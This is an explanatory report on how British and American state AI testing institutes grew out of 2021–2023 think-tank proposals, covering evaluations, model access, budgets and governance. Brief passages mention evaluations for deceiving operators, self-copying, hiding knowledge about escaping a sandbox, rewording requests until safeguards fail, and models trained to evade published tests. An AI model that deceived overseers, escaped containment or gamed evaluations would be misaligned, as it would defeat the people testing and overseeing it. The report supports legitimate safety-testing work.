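# How state AI safety testing institutes went from proposals to the UK and US institutes

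## What a state AI testing institute does

A state AI testing institute is a public body that examines the most capable AI models and reports what it finds to its government, and often to the companies that built them. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. The British institute grew out of a unit that the Prime Minister had announced seven months earlier. The American one began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia joined Britain and the United States in founding an international network of institutes in 2024. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

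Of the two oldest institutes, the British one is much better funded. Now called the AI Security Institute, it says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Models, tests and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper with which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched the British institute, describes the term as contested and uses it loosely for the cutting edge of the technology. The department also let the institute examine narrow systems, which are built for one specific task, where the potential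 for harm is high. A program that only designs proteins could be included.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It resembles a car crash test, a comparison ABC News also made. The US road safety regulator puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls and measures what happens to the dummies. AI testers also choose a bad event, stage it under controlled conditions and measure the result. For example, to test whether a model could help a novice break into a company's computer network, they build a practice network with known weaknesses, tell the model to break in, and count how many of the necessary steps it completes. They run the test many times because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. To test the safeguards, they ask the version that the public will use for the same help. If it refuses,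 they reword the request until it complies or they run out of ideas.

Test results are harder to interpret for AI models than for cars. Breaking into the practice network shows that a model can do it, but testers learn less from a failure, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned at the start that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities or establish that safeguards work. It listed testers' tendency to underestimate models among the problems that the institute might research.

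The department expected early tests to fall into four areas:

- help that a model could give to people who mean harm, for example in cybercrime or in making biological or chemical weapons
- effects on society, such as manipulation, biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of safeguards and of the security around the model
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself to other computers without human help.

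How thoroughly a tester can examine a model depends on the access its developer gives. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Such models are called "open-weight". Other developers keep the weights private and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. A tester with the weights can run the model in a locked room, inspect its internal calculations and retrain it to see how it behaves without its safeguards. With ordinary API access, a tester sees only the model's responses, and the requests pass through the developer's computers, which is a problem when the questions draw on state secrets about weapons. With this problem in mind, the British department suggested in 2023 that the institute might develop secure ways to question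 or retrain models with sensitive data.

Open-weight models raise a different problem, because their developers cannot withdraw them once people have made copies. The AI Security Institute has measured how far these models trail closed ones in cyber skills, and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, attackers will be able to download a model with the cyber skills of today's closed models in roughly half a year.

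Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release. It is valuable because the developer can fix flaws the tests find before the public has the model. According to CEPA, the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025.

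### How an institute differs from its neighbours

A regulator can set a rule, check whether a company has met it, and penalise the company or keep the product off the market. The American road safety agency, which sets national standards as well as crash-testing cars, has powers of this kind. The UK institute has none, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe. Under the department's definition, an evaluation has no pass mark. In mid-2026 CEPA still described the institute as unable to impose decisions on governments or companies. If the state has any power to stop a release, that power lies with another public body.

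In practice, British officials rely on persuasion. In an October 2026 speech, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the developers of the most powerful systems that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also promised to legislate wherever necessary, but on releases he was appealing to the companies' judgement.

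A standards body writes methods for measuring something or managing a risk, and leaves others to do the measuring. NIST has done this work for more than a century in fields far from AI. Its web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017, last revised in September 2026), lists guidelines and standards alongside testing and evaluation. The US institute is therefore partly a standards body and partly a testing body. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024) describes the institute's task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. The UK institute focuses more on hands-on testing, but it also shares methods by publishing Inspect, a free software toolkit that anyone can use to run evaluations.

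A company's own safety team has the closest access to its model, usually including the weights and training records, and can ask colleagues to fix a fault the same day. But the team works for the firm that wants to sell the product, and the firm decides how much of the team's findings to publish. Private evaluators are independent of the developer. CEPA's examples are METR, a research institute in Berkeley that specialises in testing whether models can copy themselves and operate unaided, and Apollo Research, a London start-up that looks for deception and scheming. Such groups need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and they do not ordinarily see classified information.

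A state institute also needs that consent, but it adds public accountability and a connection to the security services. The British department argued that only governments could run evaluations involving national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer helps someone make a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments guard that knowledge closely. The argument is strongest for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It is weaker for questions such as whether a chatbot flatters or misleads its users, which a university group can study without security clearance.

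In 2023 the department gave the UK institute two functions besides testing. The first was research into making AI safer, because the department reasoned that good tests alone do not make a system safe. The institute now does some of this research itself and has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. The second was to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell each other, and the department thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between.

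### Why the question arose in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success took governments by surprise. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of those evaluations took place inside the leading companies that built them. The companies had no common standard of quality, and nobody outside them, including governments, could verify the results. In early 2023, a minister who wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent had to ask the company that planned to sell it. Researchers and think tanks had argued since 2021 that governments should build the capacity to test models themselves, and in 2023 ministers had a pressing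 reason to consider the idea.

### Names, dates and parent departments

Both bodies have changed names more than once, and the British one has also changed departments. Here, "UK institute" and "US institute" refer to these bodies under every name they have had since November 2023, and "the Taskforce" refers to the British unit that came before.

| Date | Country | Name from that date | Parent department |
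|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| September 2023 | UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| November 2023 | US | US AI Safety Institute | Department of Commerce, within NIST |
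| February 2025 | UK | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| June 2025 | US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Department of Commerce, within NIST |
| July 2026 | UK | AI Security Institute (no change of name) | Cabinet Office |
| By October 2026 | US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Department of Commerce |

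The UK institute moved out of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, when the government broke up the department and shared out its functions (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). At the end of November, the institute's web page carrying a letter from its two directors still placed it in the old department (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce" at the centre of government to steer AI strategy. It is separate from the Taskforce of 2023, but the two are easy to confuse, especially because Jade Leung, formerly the institute's chief technology officer, took posts in both the institute and the new taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

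The exact date of the latest American name change is less clear. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, used the older name on 21 July, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one on 12 October. The new name probably follows from an order President Trump signed on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of "super intelligence". Knowing the institute's formal parent is also no longer enough to tell who is in charge. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried, that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office as well.

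### The jobs to be done

Any government that wants a body of this kind has the same work ahead of it, roughly in this order.

1. Make the case. Somebody has to persuade those in power that public money should pay for tests which the companies already run on their own products.
2. Choose a form. The body can be a temporary unit close to a minister, an office inside an existing agency, or an organisation with statutory footing, meaning that an act of the legislature lays down its existence and powers. The choice can stay open for years. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the US institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
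3. Find staff. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that build them, at salaries that few governments match. Besides hiring, a government can use secondment, a temporary posting to another organisation while the person remains employed by the first.
4. Get access to the models. The US institute's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 took the form of memorandums of understanding. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of how two parties will cooperate, and a court will not usually enforce it.
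5. Run the tests and report the results. The institute has to decide what to measure in the time before a release, and then how much to tell the developer, ministers, allied governments and the public.
6. Keep the mandate. What one government sets up by its own decision, the next can rename, move, starve of money or close.

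## What think tanks and researchers proposed, 2021 to 2023

### Measuring AI from inside government

In August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models.

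Whittlestone and Clark thought governments learned about AI too slowly. Companies had put facial recognition, deepfake software and recommendation algorithms into wide use before officials understood them, and officials learned about AI mainly by calling experts together after a problem had appeared. Governments already collect data on inflation, traffic and infections, and Whittlestone and Clark saw no reason to treat AI differently. Officials could draw on the many papers researchers publish openly and on standard tests for many AI skills. Studies of "scaling laws" had also found that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation, so a government that tracked computation could get a rough idea of coming advances.

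Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time so that changes become visible. They illustrated the difference with facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM then updated its system. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant differences between demographic groups. Each project measured the systems at one moment, but companies update their products frequently. Whittlestone and Clark therefore wanted governments to rerun such tests continuously and publish rankings, which would help buyers choose fairer systems and give companies a commercial reason to build them. Monitoring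 would also let officials compare trends. For example, if software for attacking computers was improving faster than software for defending them, a government could put more money into defence.

Whittlestone and Clark gave three reasons for doing this work inside government:

- Officials who set the questions are more likely to get answers they can use in policy.
- The work trains public servants who understand the technology and can advise other departments.
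- A government with its own data and tools can turn them to new questions and depends less on outside suppliers.

Universities and companies could still do parts of the work under contract, provided the government set the objectives and kept the core data and tools.

A footnote limited the plan to studying what was commercially available, and governments would not seek information beyond what "a standard customer could expect to get". Monitoring for security purposes might also involve companies sharing confidential information about emerging threats, but the plan did not include access to unreleased models. A government could therefore test a product only once it was on sale. It might foresee a dangerous model from published research or rising computation, but it could not examine the model in time for the developer to fix it before release.

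They also warned that a government might set up a measurement body that had no link to decision-makers and produced information nobody needed. To avoid this, they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to an existing policy problem. One pilot would examine which groups of people AI datasets leave out and pay for new data to fill the gaps. Another would hold competitions to find weaknesses in widely used image-recognition systems. Others would record cases of harm, or track who controlled the talent, data and computing power needed for AI progress. Most of the eight pilots would gather facts about the industry, and few would involve testing a model. A cautious government could give the work to teams in existing agencies, and a more ambitious one could create a new team or even a department.

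Whittlestone and Clark ended by predicting what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address. The knowledge gap between companies and the state would widen until some product surprised policymakers, and hurried, badly informed laws would follow. Private interests would fund measurement schemes that served commercial ends. Much of this fits British officials' accounts from 2023, when ChatGPT had surprised ministers and most testing took place inside the leading companies. But the predictions had no dates or thresholds, so it is hard to say what would have counted against them.

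### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Whittlestone also worked on proposals for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, and later became its head of AI policy. The Centre had joined the debate two months earlier, on 2 June 2021, with *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), which asked the British government to prepare for disasters larger than Covid-19. Whittlestone wrote the chapter on AI with Markus Anderljung, then at Oxford, and Jade Leung, then at OpenAI and on the Centre's board. Leung later became the UK institute's chief technology officer.

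Three of the chapter's recommendations came with prices:

- £600,000 a year for capacity to anticipate and monitor AI progress, which could sit in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, or in the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI
- £1.5 million a year to place technical experts in Parliament and the civil service
- £200,000 a year to stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their working lives.

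The stress tests resemble the UK institute's later work because testers would attack a system to find its flaws before an enemy did. But the chapter was mainly about systems that the state itself used, especially in defence. It also advised keeping AI out of the control of nuclear weapons and changing the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons. The three items with stated costs total £2.3 million a year, about 3.5% of the UK institute's present budget.

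The Centre for Long-Term Resilience repeated the request for monitoring in 2022, when the government was consulting on how to regulate AI. Whittlestone's *Response to "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI"* recommended that a central body invest in tracking AI progress and the resources that go into it. She thought several bodies might share the work of supporting regulators. In 2023 the Centre's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to that year's white paper on AI regulation, asked for a pilot scheme in which leading developers would voluntarily give the government information that only they had. It also asked for rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that people adapt to many different tasks.

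### Reports on models still in training

Mulani and Whittlestone worked out the pilot in detail in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which they wrote after interviewing policy researchers, officials and staff at AI companies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published their plan in June 2023, the same week that three leading developers pledged to give the British government "early access" to their models.

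Companies would send the government a "training run report" on each of their largest or most general new models. Ideally, an early version would arrive a month before training began. Fuller versions would follow during training, a month before release, and after release. Each report would cover the model's capabilities and the compute, or computation, used to train it. On capabilities, the company would state what it intended the model to do, which evaluations it had run, including those for dangerous abilities such as designing weapons, and what it had found. On compute, it would give the amount, the length of the training run, and the number, type and location of the chips. Officials could use the compute figures to forecast what later models would be able to do.

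Shortly before release, companies could also let officials use the finished model. Mulani and Whittlestone thought this access would be useful but could not replace the reports. Companies could run some tests that the government did not yet have the skill to run, and officials could not learn some facts, such as the amount of compute used, by using a model. Reports could also begin before the model was finished.

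The two authors wanted a very small team, with one policy manager and two subject experts, who might come on secondment. GovAI offered to take part in the secondments or help arrange them. The authors thought the team would fit best in the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the government unit then responsible for AI policy, though it could also sit in the Taskforce. The team would pass advice to regulators, standards bodies and security officials.

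Whittlestone had co-written the 2021 footnote that ruled out privileged access, but now she was asking for test results on models still in training. The plan argued that a government limited to public information would see less each year, even as the models became more capable. Until recently, developers had published the compute and design details of their large models, but in March 2023 OpenAI withheld those details for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

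Mulani and Whittlestone acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. A leak could expose a company's secrets to rivals or criminals, so they wanted strict limits on who could read the reports. The harder problem was that a company that has to report alarming results may decide not to look for them. They suggested promising companies that the government would use the information only in agreed ways, and perhaps protecting them from liability. But even with such promises, a voluntary scheme depends on companies to run demanding tests and report the results honestly.

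In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Paper launch*, a post advising the government on how to build on the early access pledge. The post introduced *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper whose many co-authors included people from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The post treated voluntary access as a first step. It recommended that companies begin by sharing information about compute and evaluations. The government should then, it said, work towards requiring reports from any company training a model above a set amount of compute, and towards being able to audit AI companies directly or through others. It also recommended that the Taskforce bring experts together, through workshops and calls for evidence, to work out how to evaluate models.

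The post also favoured some form of licensing that would require companies to get the government's permission before training a frontier model. Critics had objected that licences would protect the leading companies, because newcomers would struggle to meet the requirements. The post acknowledged that risk and proposed competition rules and legal liability alongside licences. Developers would remain responsible for some harms even if they had met every licence condition. This is hard to reconcile with the liability protection suggested a month earlier, unless the law treats what a company reports about its model separately from the harm the model does.

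The Centre published its next paper, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), in August with a security research group at the Alan Turing Institute. The briefing proposed leaving much of the testing to a market of third-party auditors, possibly accredited by the state, who would check frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. It also recommended creating a central register of models for decision-makers, collecting reports of AI accidents and misuse, and exploring licensing, registration and liability.

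From 2021 to 2023, the Centre mostly asked the government to monitor AI and obtain information from companies. A state laboratory for testing commercial models was not central to its plans. The Centre has since pressed harder for legal powers. According to Whittaker, it argued in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* in September 2025 that ministers lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and that existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments.

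### Sentinel

The most ambitious plan for a state laboratory came from two politicians of opposing parties. On 13 June 2023 Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, published a joint report through the Tony Blair Institute. Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, called for a national laboratory to test, understand and control advanced AI, and gave it the working name Sentinel. They set it three objectives:

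- Develop ways to examine advanced AI systems for safety, and to control and contain them, while working out how to regulate them. The staff would decide which evaluations were worth running and which to keep secret, because a developer might train future models on published tests, and those models could then evade scrutiny.
- Keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge in their understanding of AI, and give them trusted advice. Sentinel might, for example, judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown.
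- Support a range of research approaches, especially new kinds of AI that people can interpret and control. Blair and Hague worried that companies were putting too much of their effort into large language models.

They also listed four conditions, which they called red lines because Sentinel would probably fail without them. It would need enough money to work at the cutting edge and the freedom to form partnerships with companies quickly. To recruit top technical staff, it would need the same freedom of action as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder that Parliament had exempted from many public-sector rules. Its leader would have to be a technical expert, perhaps someone who had run a leading industry lab. It would also need strong information security to keep dangerous models from leaking and to contain dangerous systems.

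Blair and Hague used DeepMind's spending as a comparison instead of proposing a budget for Sentinel. DeepMind, Google's London AI lab, had spent about £1 billion a year, mainly on salaries and computing, before its merger with the rest of Google's AI research. Blair and Hague thought it better not to fund Sentinel at all than to fund it too little to matter globally. They estimated that the British government was spending £200 million to £300 million a year on AI, so a laboratory on DeepMind's scale would have cost three to five times as much as everything else the state was doing in the field. DeepMind's spending is a poor guide to the cost of testing, because much of its work was building new systems. Sentinel would have needed comparable resources mainly for its third objective, inventing alternatives to the companies' models.

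Companies would at first pledge to give Sentinel the code and other details of their models. If enough countries joined, governments could turn the pledge into a legal requirement. Blair and Hague also suggested that international legislation could make membership compulsory for AI companies above a certain size, and that member countries could require Sentinel's evaluations before their governments bought a model above a certain capability. The purchasing rule would not apply to developers that sold only to the public.

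Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to become, within five years, the "brain" of an international regulator resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. AI evaluators in 2023 had no treaty like the agreements that nuclear inspectors work under, and no agreed way to measure danger as inspectors measure nuclear material. Blair and Hague recognised the measurement problem, and argued that regulation and research would have to proceed together because nobody yet understood the models well enough to write stable rules. They also likened Sentinel to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The two roles require different relationships with companies, because a research laboratory of that kind would depend on their cooperation, while an inspectorate sometimes has to displease them.

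They separately proposed that the existing Taskforce work like an investment fund for research, with a leader who reported directly to the Prime Minister. Because it had no single obvious goal, unlike the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, it would first explore where it could be most useful and then ask the Prime Minister to approve a narrower mission. They thought its £100 million budget was too small and that it should be exempt from the Treasury's usual requirement to show in advance what spending will achieve. Technical experts and executives from industry would spend a year in government on "tours of duty", under a code of conduct to keep companies from gaining too much influence. They assigned safety testing of frontier models to Sentinel, but Britain later gave that work to the Taskforce and its successor.

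To pay for Sentinel, Blair and Hague proposed winding down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work, which they said had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge. They also wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers, and take more advice from leading technology companies. By contrast, *The UK Foundation Models Opportunity*, the Council's own paper, presented the Council's networks of experts as a way for the government to respond quickly and with independent advice.

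### A team of fifteen to twenty

In July 2023 Jack Clark returned to the subject with a much smaller plan. He argued in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* that the Taskforce should concentrate on evaluating frontier models. He wrote the essay while on paternity leave and warned that it might not match Anthropic's views.

Clark ranked possible tasks from P0, without which nothing else would be useful, to P3, which would be nice to have. The only P0 task was being able to put questions to any frontier model, so that the government could check companies' claims about their products, find out whether freely available models were open to misuse, and examine new models before release. The only P1 task was developing evaluations for misuse and for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The government could test for misuse by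 comparing a model's answers with classified knowledge. Clark's example of a misalignment evaluation was a test for deception, in which evaluators would ask a model how someone might break out of the restricted environment it was running in, and look for signs that it was hiding what it knew.

Clark gave a lower priority, P2, to studying effects on society, improving the science of evaluation, publishing a survey of the field every six months and suggesting regulations. He thought effects on society were very important, but that many universities, companies and think tanks were already studying them and the Taskforce had no special advantage. He ranked grants last because they can feel productive while achieving little.

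Clark thought API access would be enough for about 90% of the analysis, and that the Taskforce should handle model weights mainly when a model had no API, for instance after a leak. The figure was a practitioner's estimate with no calculation behind it. It makes sense for the task he ranked first, since that task involves asking a model questions, which an API allows. But the remaining 10% could include the work that matters most to a government, such as tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons and inspections of a model's internal calculations.

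From these tasks Clark derived a list of staff:

- three engineers to build the software for running models and collecting their answers
- two engineers to set up and maintain the computers
- one engineer in charge of the collection of evaluations
- five to ten researchers, engineers and subject experts to write new evaluations
- one communications professional
- two technical project managers
- one full-time leader, to build relationships with companies and ministers and to hire and fire.

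The list totals 15 to 20 people, 11 to 16 of whom would build or run the tests. Clark wanted this balance because government task forces usually have few technical staff, and he thought officials who cannot test a model themselves end up believing what companies tell them. He left out staff for training models, which he considered far more expensive and poorly documented. He advised renting computers from commercial cloud providers rather than using government data centres, so that the team could work quickly.

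Clark proposed a much smaller organisation than the Blair-Hague report did because the two were meant to do different jobs. Even at £250,000 a year each, Clark's twenty people would have cost £5 million a year, before computing costs. A small expert team can start testing models that others have built, but a state that also has to invent safer kinds of AI needs something closer to Sentinel.

### The argument for state testing

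Despite these differences, the proposals rest on much the same argument:

1. Frontier models may acquire abilities that could do serious harm, and those abilities can appear quickly.
2. The developers know most about these abilities, and they disclose less than they used to.
3. Developers compete with each other and profit from releasing models, so a government should not rely on their word alone.
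4. A government without its own information notices problems late and makes poor laws.
5. Tests, together with reports from developers, can supply much of the missing information.
6. Some of this work has to happen inside the state, so that officials understand the results, trust them and act on them.

The conclusion is that governments should pay for their own capacity to evaluate AI.

Mulani and Whittlestone acknowledged that the danger posed by the models of 2023 was in dispute. The argument can hold despite considerable doubt, because an inexpensive search for danger is worthwhile if it has a fair chance of finding one. A modest probability of serious harm is enough to justify a monitoring team at £600,000 a year, though a £1 billion laboratory would require a much higher probability.

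Researchers had good evidence that developers were disclosing less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, and how the company had assembled its data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, argued in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) that such choices leave private companies to decide what a government may know about the most advanced systems. It accepted that OpenAI may have had sound reasons for secrecy, but argued that an elected government has the legitimacy to decide which information is too dangerous to spread and which it needs to see.

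Distrust of companies is also a reason to doubt parts of the proposals. Clark worked for a firm that the Taskforce would test, and Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel's leader to come from the same small industry. Hiring the industry's experts gives a government their knowledge but risks regulatory capture, in which an official body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Clark himself warned that companies would lobby the Taskforce to capture it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted universities and civil society groups involved as a counterweight.

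There was less support for the claim that better information leads to better laws. Mulani and Whittlestone cited the hasty reactions of privacy regulators and education officials to ChatGPT, but those reactions show only that officials act hastily when surprised. Britain's experience with pandemics suggests that assessing risks systematically does not guarantee good preparation. Ord and colleagues judged the country fairly good at identifying risks compared with others. Yet its official risk register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people, and its plan for an influenza pandemic did not include a lockdown. A testing body can also fail by measuring the wrong thing or by reporting to people who do not act.

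#### Can tests show that a model is safe?

In *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, published on 21 July 2023, the London AI safety company Conjecture urged the Taskforce to state publicly that evaluations could not certify a model as safe. Evaluators find dangerous abilities mostly by prompting a model in many different ways. They find only the abilities that their prompts happen to bring out in one particular setting, and they cannot tell how many they have missed.

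The objection is sound when a model fails a dangerous task, but Conjecture also applied it to successes, which do show what the model can do. Evaluations can therefore give a government grounds to restrict a model, but only weak grounds to clear one. Clark had already conceded that evaluation was difficult and poorly understood. He thought a disciplined attempt was worthwhile partly because it would show policymakers, many of whom assumed that reliable tests already existed, how hard the work was. The objection does not defeat his plan as long as nobody treats the absence of alarming results as proof of safety, and Britain's 2023 policy on its institute ruled out certifying systems as safe.

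Conjecture went on to argue that testing was useless without the power to act on the results. If a failed test only blocks a model's release, the developer still has the trained model, which may leak, be used inside the company or appear in another country. Conjecture therefore wanted evaluations at intervals during training, and the power to stop a training run if the model failed. Companies would register large runs in advance. They would face close monitoring, regular audits and strict reporting duties for runs above one compute limit. By default, the law would forbid training above a second, higher limit.

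These powers would have addressed the risk that a model could do harm before its release. They also required much more confidence in early evidence than the other proposals did. Compute is easier to measure than danger, but it is only an input, and developers need less of it to build equally capable models as training methods improve. Conjecture allowed for lowering its compute limits to account for this. A parliament would still have had to ban a category of research mainly because of what future models might do.

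#### Where should a government look?

The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted most of the case for monitoring and took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from Whittlestone and Clark. It worried that a government might focus too narrowly on the models. Many harms depend on where people use a system. A model that performs well in general tests may still treat job applicants unfairly once an employer uses it to sort them, and testing the model alone will not reveal this.

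The Ada Lovelace Institute described other faults in standard tests. Developers may include the test questions in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, so that a high score reflects memorization. They often publish scores without enough information for others to reproduce them. Most tests measured accuracy on a narrow set of tasks, and few standard ones measured bias or other effects on society. A government that relied on such scores could spend money on unreliable tools.

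The Institute therefore wanted officials to monitor AI at every stage of its development and use. They would track the data and computing power used to build systems, the checks companies carry out, the number of users, known accidents and wider effects such as pollution and loss of privacy. Regulators of fields such as health and finance would supply much of this information, because they know the settings in which people use AI. But if many industries came to depend on the same few foundation models, the Institute thought it would be wasteful for every regulator to examine each one, and that a central body might deal directly with the developers.

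It suggested, as first steps, a public record of AI failures, statistics on the use of computing power, and a request that leading companies tell the government when they begin large training runs. Companies that would not share information voluntarily could be legally required to disclose it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* followed on 18 July 2023 with 18 recommendations to the government and the Taskforce.

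Testing before release and monitoring afterwards find different problems. A pre-release test can reveal that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, which a government wants to know before anyone uses the model. A laboratory would probably miss that a faulty system is causing thousands of people to lose benefits, but records of actual use can reveal it. Testing and monitoring compete mainly for money and attention. Clark was content to leave social effects largely to outside groups, but the Institute had surveyed such groups' existing projects and found many of them fragile. Some relied on volunteers or on what companies chose to publish, and others came from small organisations that might not continue.

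*What's the rush*, a blog post on British AI regulation, criticised the government's funding priorities. Under the government's white paper, existing regulators were to issue guidance on AI risks in their own fields, but they were already short of resources, and most of the new funding was going elsewhere, including to the Taskforce. A government could answer this complaint by funding both the regulators and the Taskforce.

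#### Who should do the testing?

A government that wants independent results could pay private auditors, as Janjeva and colleagues suggested, instead of building its own laboratory. The case for a state body then rests on what auditors cannot easily offer, such as knowledge of classified threats, legal powers to demand information, and officials who know enough to question what an auditor tells them. These needs justify a skilled team inside government, but that team does not have to run every test.

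Several of the proposals came from the same people, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if all were independent. Jess Whittlestone co-wrote the 2021 paper with Clark and the 2023 pilot with Mulani, worked on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals and commented on a draft of Clark's essay. Her GovAI profile lists posts at Cambridge and at the Centre, and includes *Frontier AI Regulation* among her publications. Blair and Hague wrote separately and reached a similar conclusion about state expertise.

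### The proposals side by side

The table compares what each proposal asked for. A dash marks a point that its authors left open.

| Proposal | Host | Powers over companies | Access | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord and colleagues, June 2021 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation or Alan Turing Institute | None | — | — | £600,000 a year for monitoring, £1.5 million for experts, £200,000 for stress tests |
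| Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | Existing agencies, or a new team or department | None | Public research and products on sale | — | — |
| Blair and Hague (Sentinel), June 2023 | New national laboratory | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Code and other details of models | Top technical recruits under an expert leader | No budget; DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a reference |
| Mulani and Whittlestone, June 2023 | Office for Artificial Intelligence, or the Taskforce | None | Reports before, during and after training; use of models shortly before release | 3 | — |
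| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, July 2023 | Government, with the Taskforce convening experts | Compulsory reports, audits and probably licences | Early access, plus reports on compute and evaluations | — | — |
| Clark, July 2023 | The Taskforce | None | API for about 90% of the work, weights for the rest | 15 to 20 | Within the Taskforce's £100 million |
| Conjecture, July 2023 | The Taskforce | Audits, halts to training and a ban above a compute limit | Models during training, and data on compute | — | Within the Taskforce's £100 million |
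| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2023 | Central government and existing regulators | Duty to disclose if voluntary sharing fails | Data on development, use and harm | — | — |

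## Choosing a form in Britain, from taskforce to institute

The British government announced its plan for a taskforce in March 2023, before most of that year's proposals appeared and three months before Blair and Hague called for Sentinel. At first, it wanted the taskforce more to strengthen British AI than to look for dangers in it. By November, ministers had narrowed the taskforce's job to safety and declared it permanent, without an act of Parliament.

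### The advice in early 2023

In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the government's panel of outside experts, the AI Council, wrote to the science minister asking for a plan to secure an advantage in large language models, according to *AI Council*, a web page on Cambridge's part in its work. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge computer scientist, then led the subgroup that wrote *The UK foundation Models Opportunity*, dated April 2023. The subgroup worried that only a few large companies could afford to build foundation models, and that the longer Britain waited, the harder it would be to close the gap.

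They listed seven functions for a national capability. The first was a "proving ground" where researchers would test what models can do and where they fail before anyone deploys them. The other six were responsible development, growth of British companies, adoption in areas of social need, open research, international collaboration and access to AI for national security. So ministers had official advice to test models, but only as one item in a programme mostly about building and using AI.

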